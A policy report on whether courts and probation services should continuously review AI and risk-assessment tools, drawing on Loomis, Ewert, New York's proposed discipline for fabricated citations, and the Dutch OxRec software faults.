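Judges in England and Wales may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have no web access. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a steering group under the lead AI judge examines legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead. The Judicial College trains judges to use the tools. All oversight of the tools' development and use goes through the steering group, and judges can bring concerns to it. This protects independence because judges supervise judges, and it means the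 judiciary has a body that could run a continuous review.

The judiciary has promised to keep its approach under review as the technology develops and as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks. Scottish Legal News mentions no timetable for this and no plan to sample live outputs. If the group waits for judges to raise concerns, it will hear only about the faults they notice.

### Discipline in New York

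New York may soon punish judges who fail to check AI output. In November 2026, State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", meaning laws or cases that don't exist. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate, decide how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and choose any sanction, as the Queens Daily Eagle reported in *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Judges could still use AI under the bill, which Hinchey plans to push for in the 2027 session.

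She was responding to cases in which the output check had failed. Judge Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed an intern's unauthorised use of ChatGPT for fabricated case law in one of his orders. An order from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants and included allegations not in the original complaint. India's Supreme Court has taken a similar view to Hinchey's, warning that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct, not merely an error, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*.

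The threat of discipline would probably make judges check citations more carefully. But the bill's definition would not cover a draft that misdescribes a real case, or a summary that leaves out one side's best argument. It also might not cover the wrong names and invented allegations in the Mississippi order, which were errors of fact.

### What the reader needs

An output check works only if the reader has enough time, enough skill and some source of information apart from the tool. Birss had all of these when he used ChatGPT, because he already knew the answer. A judge who asks for a summary of a thousand pages may lack the time to check it. Klapper recalls cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he couldn't find five spare hours to read the motions. A tool that summarized those motions would save little time if the judge still read them in full to check the summary, but a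 judge who read only the summary would have nothing to check it against.

Relying on the judge or mediator also assumes that errors are visible in individual cases. Many are, including fake citations and wrong names, but a slight bias is not.

Suppose a court uses a tool to draft rulings in disputes between landlords and tenants. Each year 1,000 of these cases are so close that a careful judge could decide either way, and judges working without the tool split them evenly. The tool slightly favours landlords, drafting 550 rulings for them and 450 for tenants. If the judges sign these drafts, 50 more tenants lose each year than would without the tool. Yet every draft cites the right law, states the facts correctly and gives respectable reasons. A judge who reads one carefully will find nothing wrong with it, and an appeal court would probably uphold it.

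A judge who handles 20 of the close cases might see 11 drafts for landlords and nine for tenants. An even-handed tool would produce at least 11 for landlords about 41% of the time by chance. Across all 1,000 cases, it would produce 550 or more for landlords less than 0.1% of the time. So the combined figures would clearly show a bias that no judge could detect from their own cases. To find it, someone has to collect the results and compare them with how judges decide without the tool.

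The comparison with law clerks also fails here, because a shared tool can bias decisions in the same direction in every courtroom that uses it. A clerk who favours landlords affects only one judge's cases, and another judge's clerk may favour tenants.

In mediation, the right to refuse doesn't solve the problem either. A tool might value every injury claim 4% too low, so that it suggests $9,600 for a claim worth $10,000. The claimant, the insurer and the mediator could all think this fair, so the claimant would have no reason to refuse. Over 5,000 such claims, injured people would lose $2 million.

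## The case for continuous review, and the case that no review is enough

A study of past injury claims could reveal the 4% shortfall in the last example, but it couldn't show whether the tool would still undervalue claims by 4% a year later. Advocates of continuous review say courts have to keep checking because a test result applies only to the conditions of the test. Opponents of the tools agree that conditions change, but they doubt that any amount of checking makes the tools acceptable.

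### Why a test result expires

Validation shows how well one version of a tool performed on one group of cases, under the law at the time, with staff using it in a particular way. Any of these can change. When one does, the tool's scores or drafts still look the same, so the people who read them have no reason to suspect that the test result no longer applies.

New kinds of cases are one reason an AI tool can perform worse after it has been tested. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article about AI in US federal agencies, gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID claims badly. A court in a rural county, where people miss hearings because they live two hours from the courthouse, could have a similar problem with a bail tool built on data from city defendants.

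The law can change more abruptly. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled a precedent that for about ninety years had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A legal research tool that got full marks on a test of this subject in May would have been wrong in July if its maker hadn't updated it. The answer key would be wrong by then too, so anyone who repeated the same test would give the tool full marks for outdated law. Policy changes can similarly affect risk scores. If prosecutors stop charging people for minor drug possession, fewer people may count as reoffending even if nobody behaves differently.

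The software may also change. MacKenzie (2026), in *Five Guardrails Every Court Needs for AI*, warns that vendors update their systems, sometimes without notice. (He is a retired judge writing for a firm that offers AI training and consulting, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.) An update can matter even when the overall results look the same. Caputo imagines a benefits model that relied heavily on work history but, after retraining, relies on medical evidence instead. The model might approve as many claims as before, but claimants would need different evidence to win.

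Sometimes the tool stays the same but people use it differently. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin judgment, describes this happening with COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff place, manage and treat offenders, but judges began using it in sentencing. The state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't consider. If those staff became busier and overrode it in only 2% of cases, their decisions would probably get worse.

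People also adapt to a tool once they know how it works. COMPAS draws partly on an interview, so a defendant who learns which answers raise the score has a reason to give different ones. In a divorce, a spouse using Family Winner could exaggerate how much the house matters. A validation study based on records from before the tool existed can't detect this behavior.

Some of these changes have a date, such as a new law or software release, so a court could retest the tool then, provided the vendor tells it about the release. Caputo proposes requiring federal agencies to give notice of any update that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or particular groups of people, and to explain its expected impact. Continuous review has the clearest advantage for changes in the mix of cases, staff habits and people's tactics, because these tend to happen gradually, with no particular day that would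 prompt a retest.

### What a falling reoffending rate does to a score

Suppose a tool gives a man a 40% chance of reoffending. When researchers validated it, 30% of all the people it scored reoffended, and it was well calibrated, so 40 of every 100 people with his score did. If the overall rate then falls to 20%, perhaps because more people have jobs, the tool still gives him a 40% chance.

Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, can show what his score now means. A 40% chance is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, and the old overall rate of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. Dividing 0.667 by 0.429 gives 1.56, so people who reoffend are 1.56 times as likely to get this score as people who don't. If the tool's evidence is as strong as before, this ratio stays the same. The new overall rate of 20% is odds of 0.25, and multiplying that by 1.56 gives his new odds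 of 0.389, or a chance of about 28%.

| Score from the tool | True rate when 30% of people reoffend | True rate when 20% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 40% | 28% |
| 60% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% |

Every score is now too high, but the tool ranks people as well as before, so the AUC stays the same. A court that detains everyone with a predicted risk above 35% would now detain people with scores between 35% and 48% whose true risk is below 35%.

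A stable AUC, such as PATTERN's, gives a court only limited reassurance, because predicted rates of reoffending can drift from actual rates while the AUC stays the same. A study that tested calibration would find the drift, but only when its results arrived. A review team could find it sooner by comparing predicted with actual reoffending as outcomes came in.

The example shows that a serious error can go unnoticed, but not that such errors are common. It assumes a large fall in the overall rate, from 30% to 20%. If the rate fell only to 28%, the man's 40% score would correspond to an actual chance of about 38%, and few judges would treat him differently because of that.

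### What two supreme courts required

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

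Loomis argued that the sentencing judge's use of COMPAS had denied him due process, because its formula was a trade secret, its scores described groups and not individuals, and it took gender into account. In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

The judgment nevertheless contains some of the strongest language any court has used about checking these tools. The court said they must be "constantly monitored and re-normed for accuracy" because populations change. Re-norming means recalculating a tool's scale against a newer comparison group. The court also said that places using such tools must make sure they can maintain them and monitor their accuracy.

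The court's order was much more modest. A sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including one that the tool needs constant monitoring. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider the scores when deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, but not as the deciding factor, and they must explain the other reasons that support the sentence.

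The court did not order anyone to monitor COMPAS, and it set no minimum standard for its continued use. It let judges keep using the tool even though Wisconsin, which had chosen it in 2012, still hadn't finished validating it on the state's own population. A judge who reads the warnings learns that COMPAS needs monitoring, but not whether anyone is doing it. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted sentencing judges to put more on the record about the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

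In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a challenge to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples) and is serving two life sentences, challenged the tools because their developers had tested them mainly on people who weren't Indigenous. Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible.

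The government argued that this was only a duty to keep accurate records. Two of the nine judges agreed, but the majority held that the duty also applied to test scores and that the service had breached it. The service had known about concerns over the tools since 2000 but had not researched whether those concerns were justified.

Ewert only had to show that the service had good reason to doubt the tools and hadn't checked them. He didn't have to prove that the tools were wrong, and his own expert couldn't say whether any cultural bias was small enough to tolerate. This standard is important because a prisoner can't run a validation study, while the service has the records and can hire researchers.

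Still, the judgment does not require continuous review. To keep using the tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, then change or stop its use of them if the results warranted it. The phrase "up to date" might support a duty to repeat this research, but the court didn't say so. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) summarises the ruling as a duty to show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners, which sounds stricter than the judgment. The ruling depends on a law about federal prisons, so it doesn't impose the same duty on courts or mediators.

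### Monitoring or waiting for a lawsuit

Caputo argues that consistent monitoring would be cheaper and less harmful than relying on lawsuits, which lead an agency to check its system only after the system has harmed someone. He gives no figures to support this, and he is writing about federal agencies, not courts.

Ewert's case shows how slow the alternative can be. He first complained in April 2000, and in June 2018 he won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the test results can affect security classifications, parole hearings and permission to leave prison under escort. Other Indigenous prisoners were exposed to the same possible bias throughout those years.

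The evidence that monitoring is cheaper is weaker. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists US disputes over technology in criminal justice, most of them about policing, and records settlements of $105,000 over a police intelligence programme in Pasco County, Florida, and $200,000 over a mistaken facial recognition match in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana. Both are less than Los Angeles is paying for its drafting tool. These amounts may leave out much of the legal cost, but a court pays that cost only if someone sues, whereas it would pay for a review team every year. For a small court, waiting for a lawsuit could easily be cheaper.

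Testing a tool only once is cheaper than reviewing it continuously, partly because other people bear the consequences of its errors. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that these consequences currently fall on marginalised groups, who are disproportionately likely to be wrongly rated high-risk. It proposes making the companies that provide the tools, or in some circumstances the decision-makers, legally liable for these errors. A company that expected to pay for its tool's errors would have a good reason to look for them.

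Liability would not remove the need for monitoring, however, because a person who sues needs evidence that the tool made a mistake. Loomis could check the answers about his criminal history that COMPAS used, but not how COMPAS weighed them. Records from continuous review could provide some of the evidence that people in his position lack.

### Why opponents think review is not enough

Some people think nobody should lose their liberty because of what similar people have done, and they will not accept COMPAS however low its error rate is. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that the tool can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The state's corrections department explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision before will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never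 committed a violent offence. Better calibration wouldn't necessarily change this.

The court also called risk assessment a "poor fit" for deciding the length or severity of a sentence, because a sentence has purposes besides preventing reoffending, such as punishing people as they deserve. A review that compares scores with later arrests can't show whether a sentence was deserved.

People may agree that accuracy and fairness matter but disagree about how to measure them. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were well calibrated for both groups. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) uses this dispute to show that audits of the same data can reach opposite conclusions if nobody has agreed on the criteria. A court that wanted to keep its tool could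 choose the measure on which the tool does best.

Opponents also argue that review can make a bad tool look respectable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies therefore give agencies false confidence in faulty tools. His criticism applies most directly to people who check individual decisions, but a weak review programme could create the same false confidence.

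The aftermath of Loomis gives some support to this concern. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company behind COMPAS, says the court "affirms" the tool's use in sentencing, though it also quotes the condition that judges observe the court's cautions. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica article republished by Urban Milwaukee, suggests that judges may find those cautions hard to follow.

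Ewert's case provides stronger evidence. When the correctional service closed his complaint in June 2005, it told him it was reviewing its assessment tools. Two federal courts dismissed his legal challenge, in 2007 and 2008, partly because this review was under way. The service never completed the research, as the Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research centre, points out. So the promise of a review helped protect the tools from challenge for about a decade.

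Caputo's own proposals could have a similar effect. He wants courts to presume that the technical side of an agency's decision is reasonable if the agency has followed a set programme of auditing and monitoring. People could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but the presumption would make it harder for someone harmed by a flaw the auditors had missed.

Oversight can also shift blame to staff, which Green says lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. In Wisconsin, judges must decide how much weight to give a COMPAS score without knowing how the developer calculates it. If the score misleads them, the developer can point out that the judges received written warnings. Caputo suggests tracking how often each official overrides a tool, since someone who never does may not be checking its output. This is sensible, but managers could use the record to blame an overworked clerk for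 trusting a tool the managers chose.

The hardest objection to answer is that some harm is permanent. A man who spends eight months in jail because of a faulty score may lose his job and his home, and nobody can give him back the time. Finding the fault afterwards doesn't necessarily help the people it has already affected. The Supreme Court of Canada left every past decision in place, so a prisoner who wanted to overturn one would have to challenge it separately. Caputo accepts that it may be impractical to cancel every decision made with a faulty system when there are millions. Review can limit the number of people harmed, but reviewers can learn from real outcomes only after someone has been harmed.

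More than 100 civil rights and community groups opposed using risk assessment tools before trial in a joint statement, *The Use of Pretrial "Risk Assessment" Instruments* (2018). They wanted courts to end money bail and release most accused people without such tools. Where courts kept the tools, the groups still wanted independent experts to revalidate them regularly.

### The errors people make without a tool

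Without a tool, a judge still has to decide whom to release and whom to imprison. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin observed that officials make many criminal justice decisions without tested facts. How long to supervise someone, for example, has often depended on a judge's intuition or a corrections officer's usual practice. Judges who rely on intuition can also be biased, and few courts measure how often those judges are wrong.

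In Ewert's case, the Canadian government argued that the tools reduce bias in clinicians' subjective assessments. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that this was all the more reason to make sure the results were accurate. A formula has the advantage that researchers can test it on thousands of cases, but this is little help to a prisoner if nobody has tested it on people like him.

The reply also needs evidence that judges decide better with the tool than without it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, treats this as a separate question from how well a tool predicts and whether it predicts better than a judge. It concludes that existing criminal justice tools have meaningful predictive power, though the evidence on their performance is more limited than people sometimes assume. A tool that predicts better than judges could still make their decisions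 worse if they followed it when it was wrong and ignored it when it was right.

Removing an AI tool wouldn't stop courts from reasoning about people from group patterns, because a judge's intuition also comes partly from experience with similar defendants. But a judge can hear what is different about the person in court and explain the decision in terms that the person can challenge, so comparing tools with judges doesn't fully answer the objection to judging people by group statistics.

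Reviews do sometimes end a tool's use, which makes it easier to answer the charge that review merely legitimises bad tools. The Canadian service had previously researched some other risk assessment tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, but it never finished that work for the tools in Ewert's case. MacKenzie says courts must correct, suspend or withdraw a tool that becomes unreliable or unfair. A court could also make its approval of a tool expire unless reviewers finish their work by a fixed date, so that delay would no longer help to keep the tool in use.

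Courts would need better records to settle how these tools compare with unaided judgment. *Requirement 10* of the recommendations on risk assessment tools by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, calls for data on individual judges' decisions before and after a change such as the introduction of a tool. It says authorities should arrange and fund data collection when they buy or require a tool. When some of the group's members tried to assess California's pretrial risk assessment law, they found that the data on people in jail awaiting trial was inadequate. They also couldn't find data or studies showing how the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk would affect how many people would be released.

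## Do tools that passed validation go wrong in service?

The clearest evidence that a validated tool can go wrong in service comes from the Netherlands, where probation officers used OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool) for almost eight years. Its developers had tested it on Dutch data before the officers began using it. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the installed software in 2025, and its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", February 2026) concluded that the probation services had never applied the tool correctly.

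### How probation officers used OxRec

The three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment or a ban on visiting certain places would make reoffending less likely. Probation officers had to complete OxRec each time they prepared this advice, and they used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mentioned OxRec results. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the full number is probably higher.

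OxRec has 13 multiple-choice questions on matters such as age, drug use, income and earlier violent offences. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed weight, and a formula turns the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one year and within two. OxRec predicts violent reoffending separately from reoffending of any kind. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, a two-year chance of general reoffending below 30% counted as low risk, 30% to 49% as medium and 50% or more as high. For violent reoffending, medium risk began at 10% and high risk at 30%.

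### What the Dutch validation found

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch services wanted to use it on a different population, which included people serving community sentences and suspects not yet convicted. They asked the developers to validate it first, and the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012.

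OxRec's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 0.75 in the original Swedish study but 0.68 in the Netherlands. By the inspectors' benchmarks, that is a drop from reasonable to limited. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less, so OxRec greatly overestimated their risk. The developers recalibrated it by multiplying every prediction by the same factor, which made the average prediction match the actual reoffending rate.

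This corrected the average but left the Swedish weights in place. If drug use predicts reoffending less strongly in the Netherlands than in Sweden, the recalibrated tool still overestimates drug users' risk relative to everyone else's. To correct that, the developers would have had to retrain the tool by recalculating all its weights from Dutch data. The inspectors point out that the services could have had this done at the time of the validation, or later with the data they had gathered since 2018.

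The services also defined 11 of the 13 items differently from the original researchers. In Sweden, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The developers thought such differences might partly explain the lower AUC. PATTERN, the US federal prison tool, had the same problem with several of its items.

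Two other items from the Swedish version were missing. The services dropped migration background because treating people differently on that ground would have been unconstitutional, and the developers left out severe mental illness because they had no Dutch data on it. The other weights were not recalculated for either change. Everyone received 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The formula also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so a man with psychosis got too low a score, and his probation officer had no way to enter the diagnosis.

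### Three faults in the installed software

These were all design weaknesses, and a careful reader of the published study could have found them. The inspectors found three more faults by reading the program's code, design documents and change log. All three dated from 2018, when the services began using the tool.

The most serious error was that the programmers had swapped OxRec's formula for people who have been in prison with its formula for people who haven't. This made the predicted risk too low for former prisoners and too high for everyone else. Almost half of former prisoners are in contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026). Part of that gap reflects former prisoners' longer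 criminal records, which OxRec counts separately, so the swap would usually have changed a score by less than the full gap.

The programmers had also entered the wrong weight for drug use in the formula for general reoffending, 0.512 instead of 0.571. OxRec is a Cox model, a standard method for estimating how soon an event will happen, in which the weights act as exponents. A weight of 0.571 multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77. The installed weight multiplied it by 1.67, about 6% less. For a drug user whose correct two-year risk was 50%, this error alone would have lowered the score to about 48% and the category from high risk to medium. Most drug users would have stayed in the same category.

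The third fault made the software treat people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had never been there. The swap then gave them the correct formula, the one for prisoners, so the two faults cancelled out for this group.

That makes the repair riskier than it looks, because correcting only the swap would give short-term prisoners the wrong formula for the first time. The Dutch justice ministry told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the services had repaired the swap in autumn 2025. It said only that the six-month fault had no further consequences, which was true only while the formulas were swapped. The services had made some other changes by then, possibly including a fix for the six-month fault, and the ministry promised a full check of the software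 before anyone used OxRec again.

### What the 21% figure means

The inspectors estimated how often the tool would have put a person in a different risk category if the services had used it as its developers intended.

| Category from the Dutch software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of the simulated cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. When it overestimated the risk, it did so by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the two swapped formulas differ less, so the errors averaged about one point.

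These cases were simulated. In Annex B, the inspectors explain that they generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once with the correct formula and once as the Dutch software did it. Each combination counted once, whether it matched thousands of people on probation or nobody. The 21% therefore can't be applied to the 43,500 annual uses to estimate how many people got the wrong category.

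The mix of simulated cases probably differs a lot from a real caseload. The inspectors had to include the missing items in the combinations to measure their effect, so about half the simulated people presumably had a severe mental illness. The real share must be far lower, and this group's scores were always too low on the mental illness item.

The question about time in prison has four answers, and three of them cover six months or more. If the combinations are spread evenly across the answers, three-quarters of the simulated people had been in prison for at least that long, and the swap lowered their risk. The inspectors don't say what share of the real caseload had been in prison that long, but probation officers also write about many suspects and people with community sentences. The next table shows how much this could matter, using invented error rates that fit the published 21% in both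 rows.

| Wrong category among long-term prisoners | Wrong category among everyone else | Overall, if 75% are long-term prisoners | Overall, if 20% are long-term prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 21% | 12% |
| 17% | 33% | 21% | 30% |

The true share of people in the wrong category could therefore be well below or well above 21%. The direction of the errors is also uncertain. Dutch press reports stressed that OxRec had often underestimated risk, but in a caseload with few long-term prisoners it may have overestimated risk more often.

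The ministry also wrongly attributed the whole 21% to faults in the software. The simulation included the effect of the two missing items, so fixing the code perfectly would still leave some of the errors. State Secretary Claudia van Bruggen (2026) repeated the ministry's claim in March when she answered a member of parliament's questions in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*.

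She also said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct their judgment. That is a fair point about the advice, but if the services still have the officers' answers, they could recalculate the scores with the correct formula and count how many people change category, much as reviewers in the United States did for 130,669 federal prisoners. The count would not include the effect of severe mental illness, because the software had no question about it, but it would be based on real people.

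Nobody knows how many sentences or release decisions the errors changed. A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary, which represents the Dutch courts, said that judges weigh all the facts and that probation advice is only one of them, according to ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*. ANP also quoted Victim Support Netherlands, which warned that any wrong estimate could lead to earlier leave, lighter conditions or less supervision than a person needed.

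### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The officers' final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, an override rate of 22%. This doesn't prove that they followed the tool. An officer's judgment and a formula's result will often agree independently when both are based on a long criminal history, and the inspectors had no record of what officers thought before they saw the score.

However, the services encouraged officers to give the score a lot of weight. The software displayed it immediately before asking for the officer's final judgment, and an officer who disagreed had to explain why. A training podcast told staff that their own judgment without OxRec was no more reliable than tossing a coin. Officers told the inspectors that the tool counted as much as their own assessment and sometimes decided doubtful cases. Some also said they still had to justify their conclusions in full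 and could depart from the score. The inspectors interviewed only five officers. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgment more than anything else.

Even a sceptical officer would have struggled to spot the swap. The software didn't show the weights, and a prediction of 34% looks as plausible as the 39% the correct formula might have given. Officers often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend, so they had little chance to learn from experience that the scores were wrong.

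The inspectors found that no person or committee was in charge of the tools, that the services had no plans for periodic validation, and that they had too few software tests to detect the faults. The services also believed the European Union's AI Act didn't cover OxRec because it doesn't keep learning from new data. The inspectors disagree and classify it as a high-risk AI system, although most of the law's requirements will not apply to existing systems like it until August 2030.

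The services had a clear opportunity to examine the tool in 2020, when Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned that OxRec's score for a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The services replied that OxRec didn't ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed results by only 0% to 2% on average. They did not measure whether the tool discriminated. Five years later the inspectors concluded that both neighbourhood and income were likely proxies for race or nationality, and that using them without strict safeguards was unlawful. They added that if the neighbourhood score makes so little difference, it probably doesn't improve the predictions enough to justify keeping it. The ministry has said the services will investigate the question.

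### From discovery to pause

The inspectors told the boards of the three organisations about their first findings in July 2025. The services repaired the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool. On 15 December, the Algorithm Register still listed OxRec as in use. The entry included the fact that the services were repeating the Dutch validation, but not the software faults.

The services stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report. Jessica Westerik, speaking for all three services, called the conclusions "confronting as well as valuable" (ANP, *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*). Asked why the pause had taken so long, van Bruggen said it affected the daily work of many officers and the services needed time to agree on new procedures. The inspectors had thought it logical to suspend the tool if the services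 could not fix the faults quickly, but accepted that they had not studied how a suspension would affect the work.

Probation officers now rely on their structured assessment, with a second officer or a group of colleagues checking the advice. A service with this fallback ready in advance could have paused OxRec within days, so some of the seven-month delay came from not having planned for failure. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a note prepared for the state secretary, sets out the aim of bringing OxRec back once the services have made all the improvements.

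Van Bruggen expected to give parliament a progress update in autumn 2026. The government referred to the same update in another set of written answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, when a member asked about the effects of changes to the algorithms on public safety. The update did not seem to be public by early October.

### A fault at launch is different from drift

OxRec's software had implementation errors, meaning that it computed something other than the validated method, and it was equally wrong throughout its use. It is therefore not an example of a tool deteriorating through drift, which begins only after validation.

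A test at launch would almost certainly have exposed the swap. Someone could have invented a few dozen people, calculated their scores by hand from the published formula and checked whether the new software gave the same results. But a tester who tried only short-term prisoners without drug problems would have found a perfect match, because the faults cancelled out for them. Test cases therefore need to cover every part of the formula, including both sides of each cut-off.

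Researchers often calculate the scores themselves when they revalidate a tool, so revalidation could have missed the fault and would have missed the hand-scoring errors in PATTERN. A better test would compare the scores that officers saw with later reoffending. Even then, the result could mislead, as these invented averages show.

| Average two-year risk of reoffending | |
|---|---|
| Scores from the installed software | 34% |
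| Scores from the published formula, for the same people | 39% |
| People who actually reoffended | 35% |

The installed tool's scores average only one point below the actual rate, so it looks well calibrated overall. But the software subtracts five points from every prediction, and the published formula overestimates risk by four points, perhaps because of drift. If programmers only fixed the code, the average prediction would become less accurate. Reviewers need all three figures to tell an implementation error from drift and decide whether to repair the software, recalibrate the formula or do both.

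The other tools the inspectors examined were STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which Dutch probation officers use to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated these scores, although it did not combine them as the manuals require. But the services had never validated any of the tools. Other researchers had tested STATIC-99R on Dutch men, using data from 1995 to 2002, and found an AUC of 0.74, but they did not check calibration. The services had no Dutch validation for the other two, so the meaning of the three scores in the Netherlands is largely unknown.

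Software without AI can fail as OxRec did. People divorcing in England and Wales use Form E to disclose what they own and owe. In late 2015 the Ministry of Justice acknowledged that the calculator in the online version had failed to deduct some debts, which made people look richer than they were. Thousands of cases contained the faulty form. As with OxRec, each total looked plausible by itself, and somebody had to redo the arithmetic to find the mistake.

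The Dutch case is strong evidence for testing installed software at launch and after every change, as the inspectors recommend. It supports continuous review less directly. A standing team that recalculated a handful of live scores each month would probably have found the swap in 2018, but so would a single competent test before launch. The argument for a standing team is that the services skipped that test and nobody was responsible for asking about it afterwards. A supporter of periodic testing could answer that a yearly check of the code would also have found the swap, though only after some months of wrong scores.

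### The evidence for drift

The best measurements of drift in a justice tool come from the yearly reviews of PATTERN. Over successive reviews, the tool's overestimate of Black men's risk, relative to white men with the same scores, grew, while its ability to rank people hardly changed. The PSA, the pretrial tool that New Mexico uses, also had similar AUCs, a measure of ranking ability, in two studies of the same county a few years apart. On this evidence, a fixed formula can keep ranking people about equally well for several years while its calibration for particular groups gets worse.

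OxRec adds little evidence on this question. Its overestimates in the Dutch validation came from using a Swedish formula in the Netherlands, and the developers found them before launch. The tool may have drifted since then, because it was recalibrated on data about people from 2011 and 2012, but the services had not checked for drift when the inspectors examined it. They are now repeating the validation, which could show for the first time whether the tool has drifted.

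Tools that run on language models can change much more suddenly, because the provider can replace the model overnight. The Stanford tests of legal research products date from 2024, so a court can't use them to judge how well its current version performs.

An update can also change which questions a tool gets wrong without changing its overall error rate. Suppose a court tests a research tool on 200 questions and it gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 15%. After an update, it again gets 30 wrong, but 20 of them are questions it used to get right. A judge who had learned to double-check the tool on sentencing law, where the old version was weak, might trust it on housing law, where the new version is worse.

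To find answers that an update has made worse, testers have to keep the result for every question and put the same questions to each new version. They should ask each question several times, since a language model can answer the same question differently even without an update. There seem to be no published tests of this kind on the drafting tools that courts use, so nobody can say with confidence how often an update makes one worse. The risk exists in principle, but there is much less evidence that it has harmed court users than that plain software errors have.

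### Records that would show how common such failures are

Outsiders who examined the code or formulas of OxRec and PATTERN in detail found mistakes in both tools that had got past an earlier validation. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that most validated tools have such mistakes. The Dutch inspectors chose the probation services partly because their preliminary research had pointed to risks there, and they found no scoring errors in the three other tools they examined.

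To learn how common the faults are, courts and probation services would have to record the answers that staff entered, the version of the software, the score it produced and the final human judgment. Anyone with the published formula could then recalculate the scores and count the errors in real people's scores. For drafting and research tools, the equivalent record is the question or document the judge supplied, the version of the model, its answer and the corrections people made.

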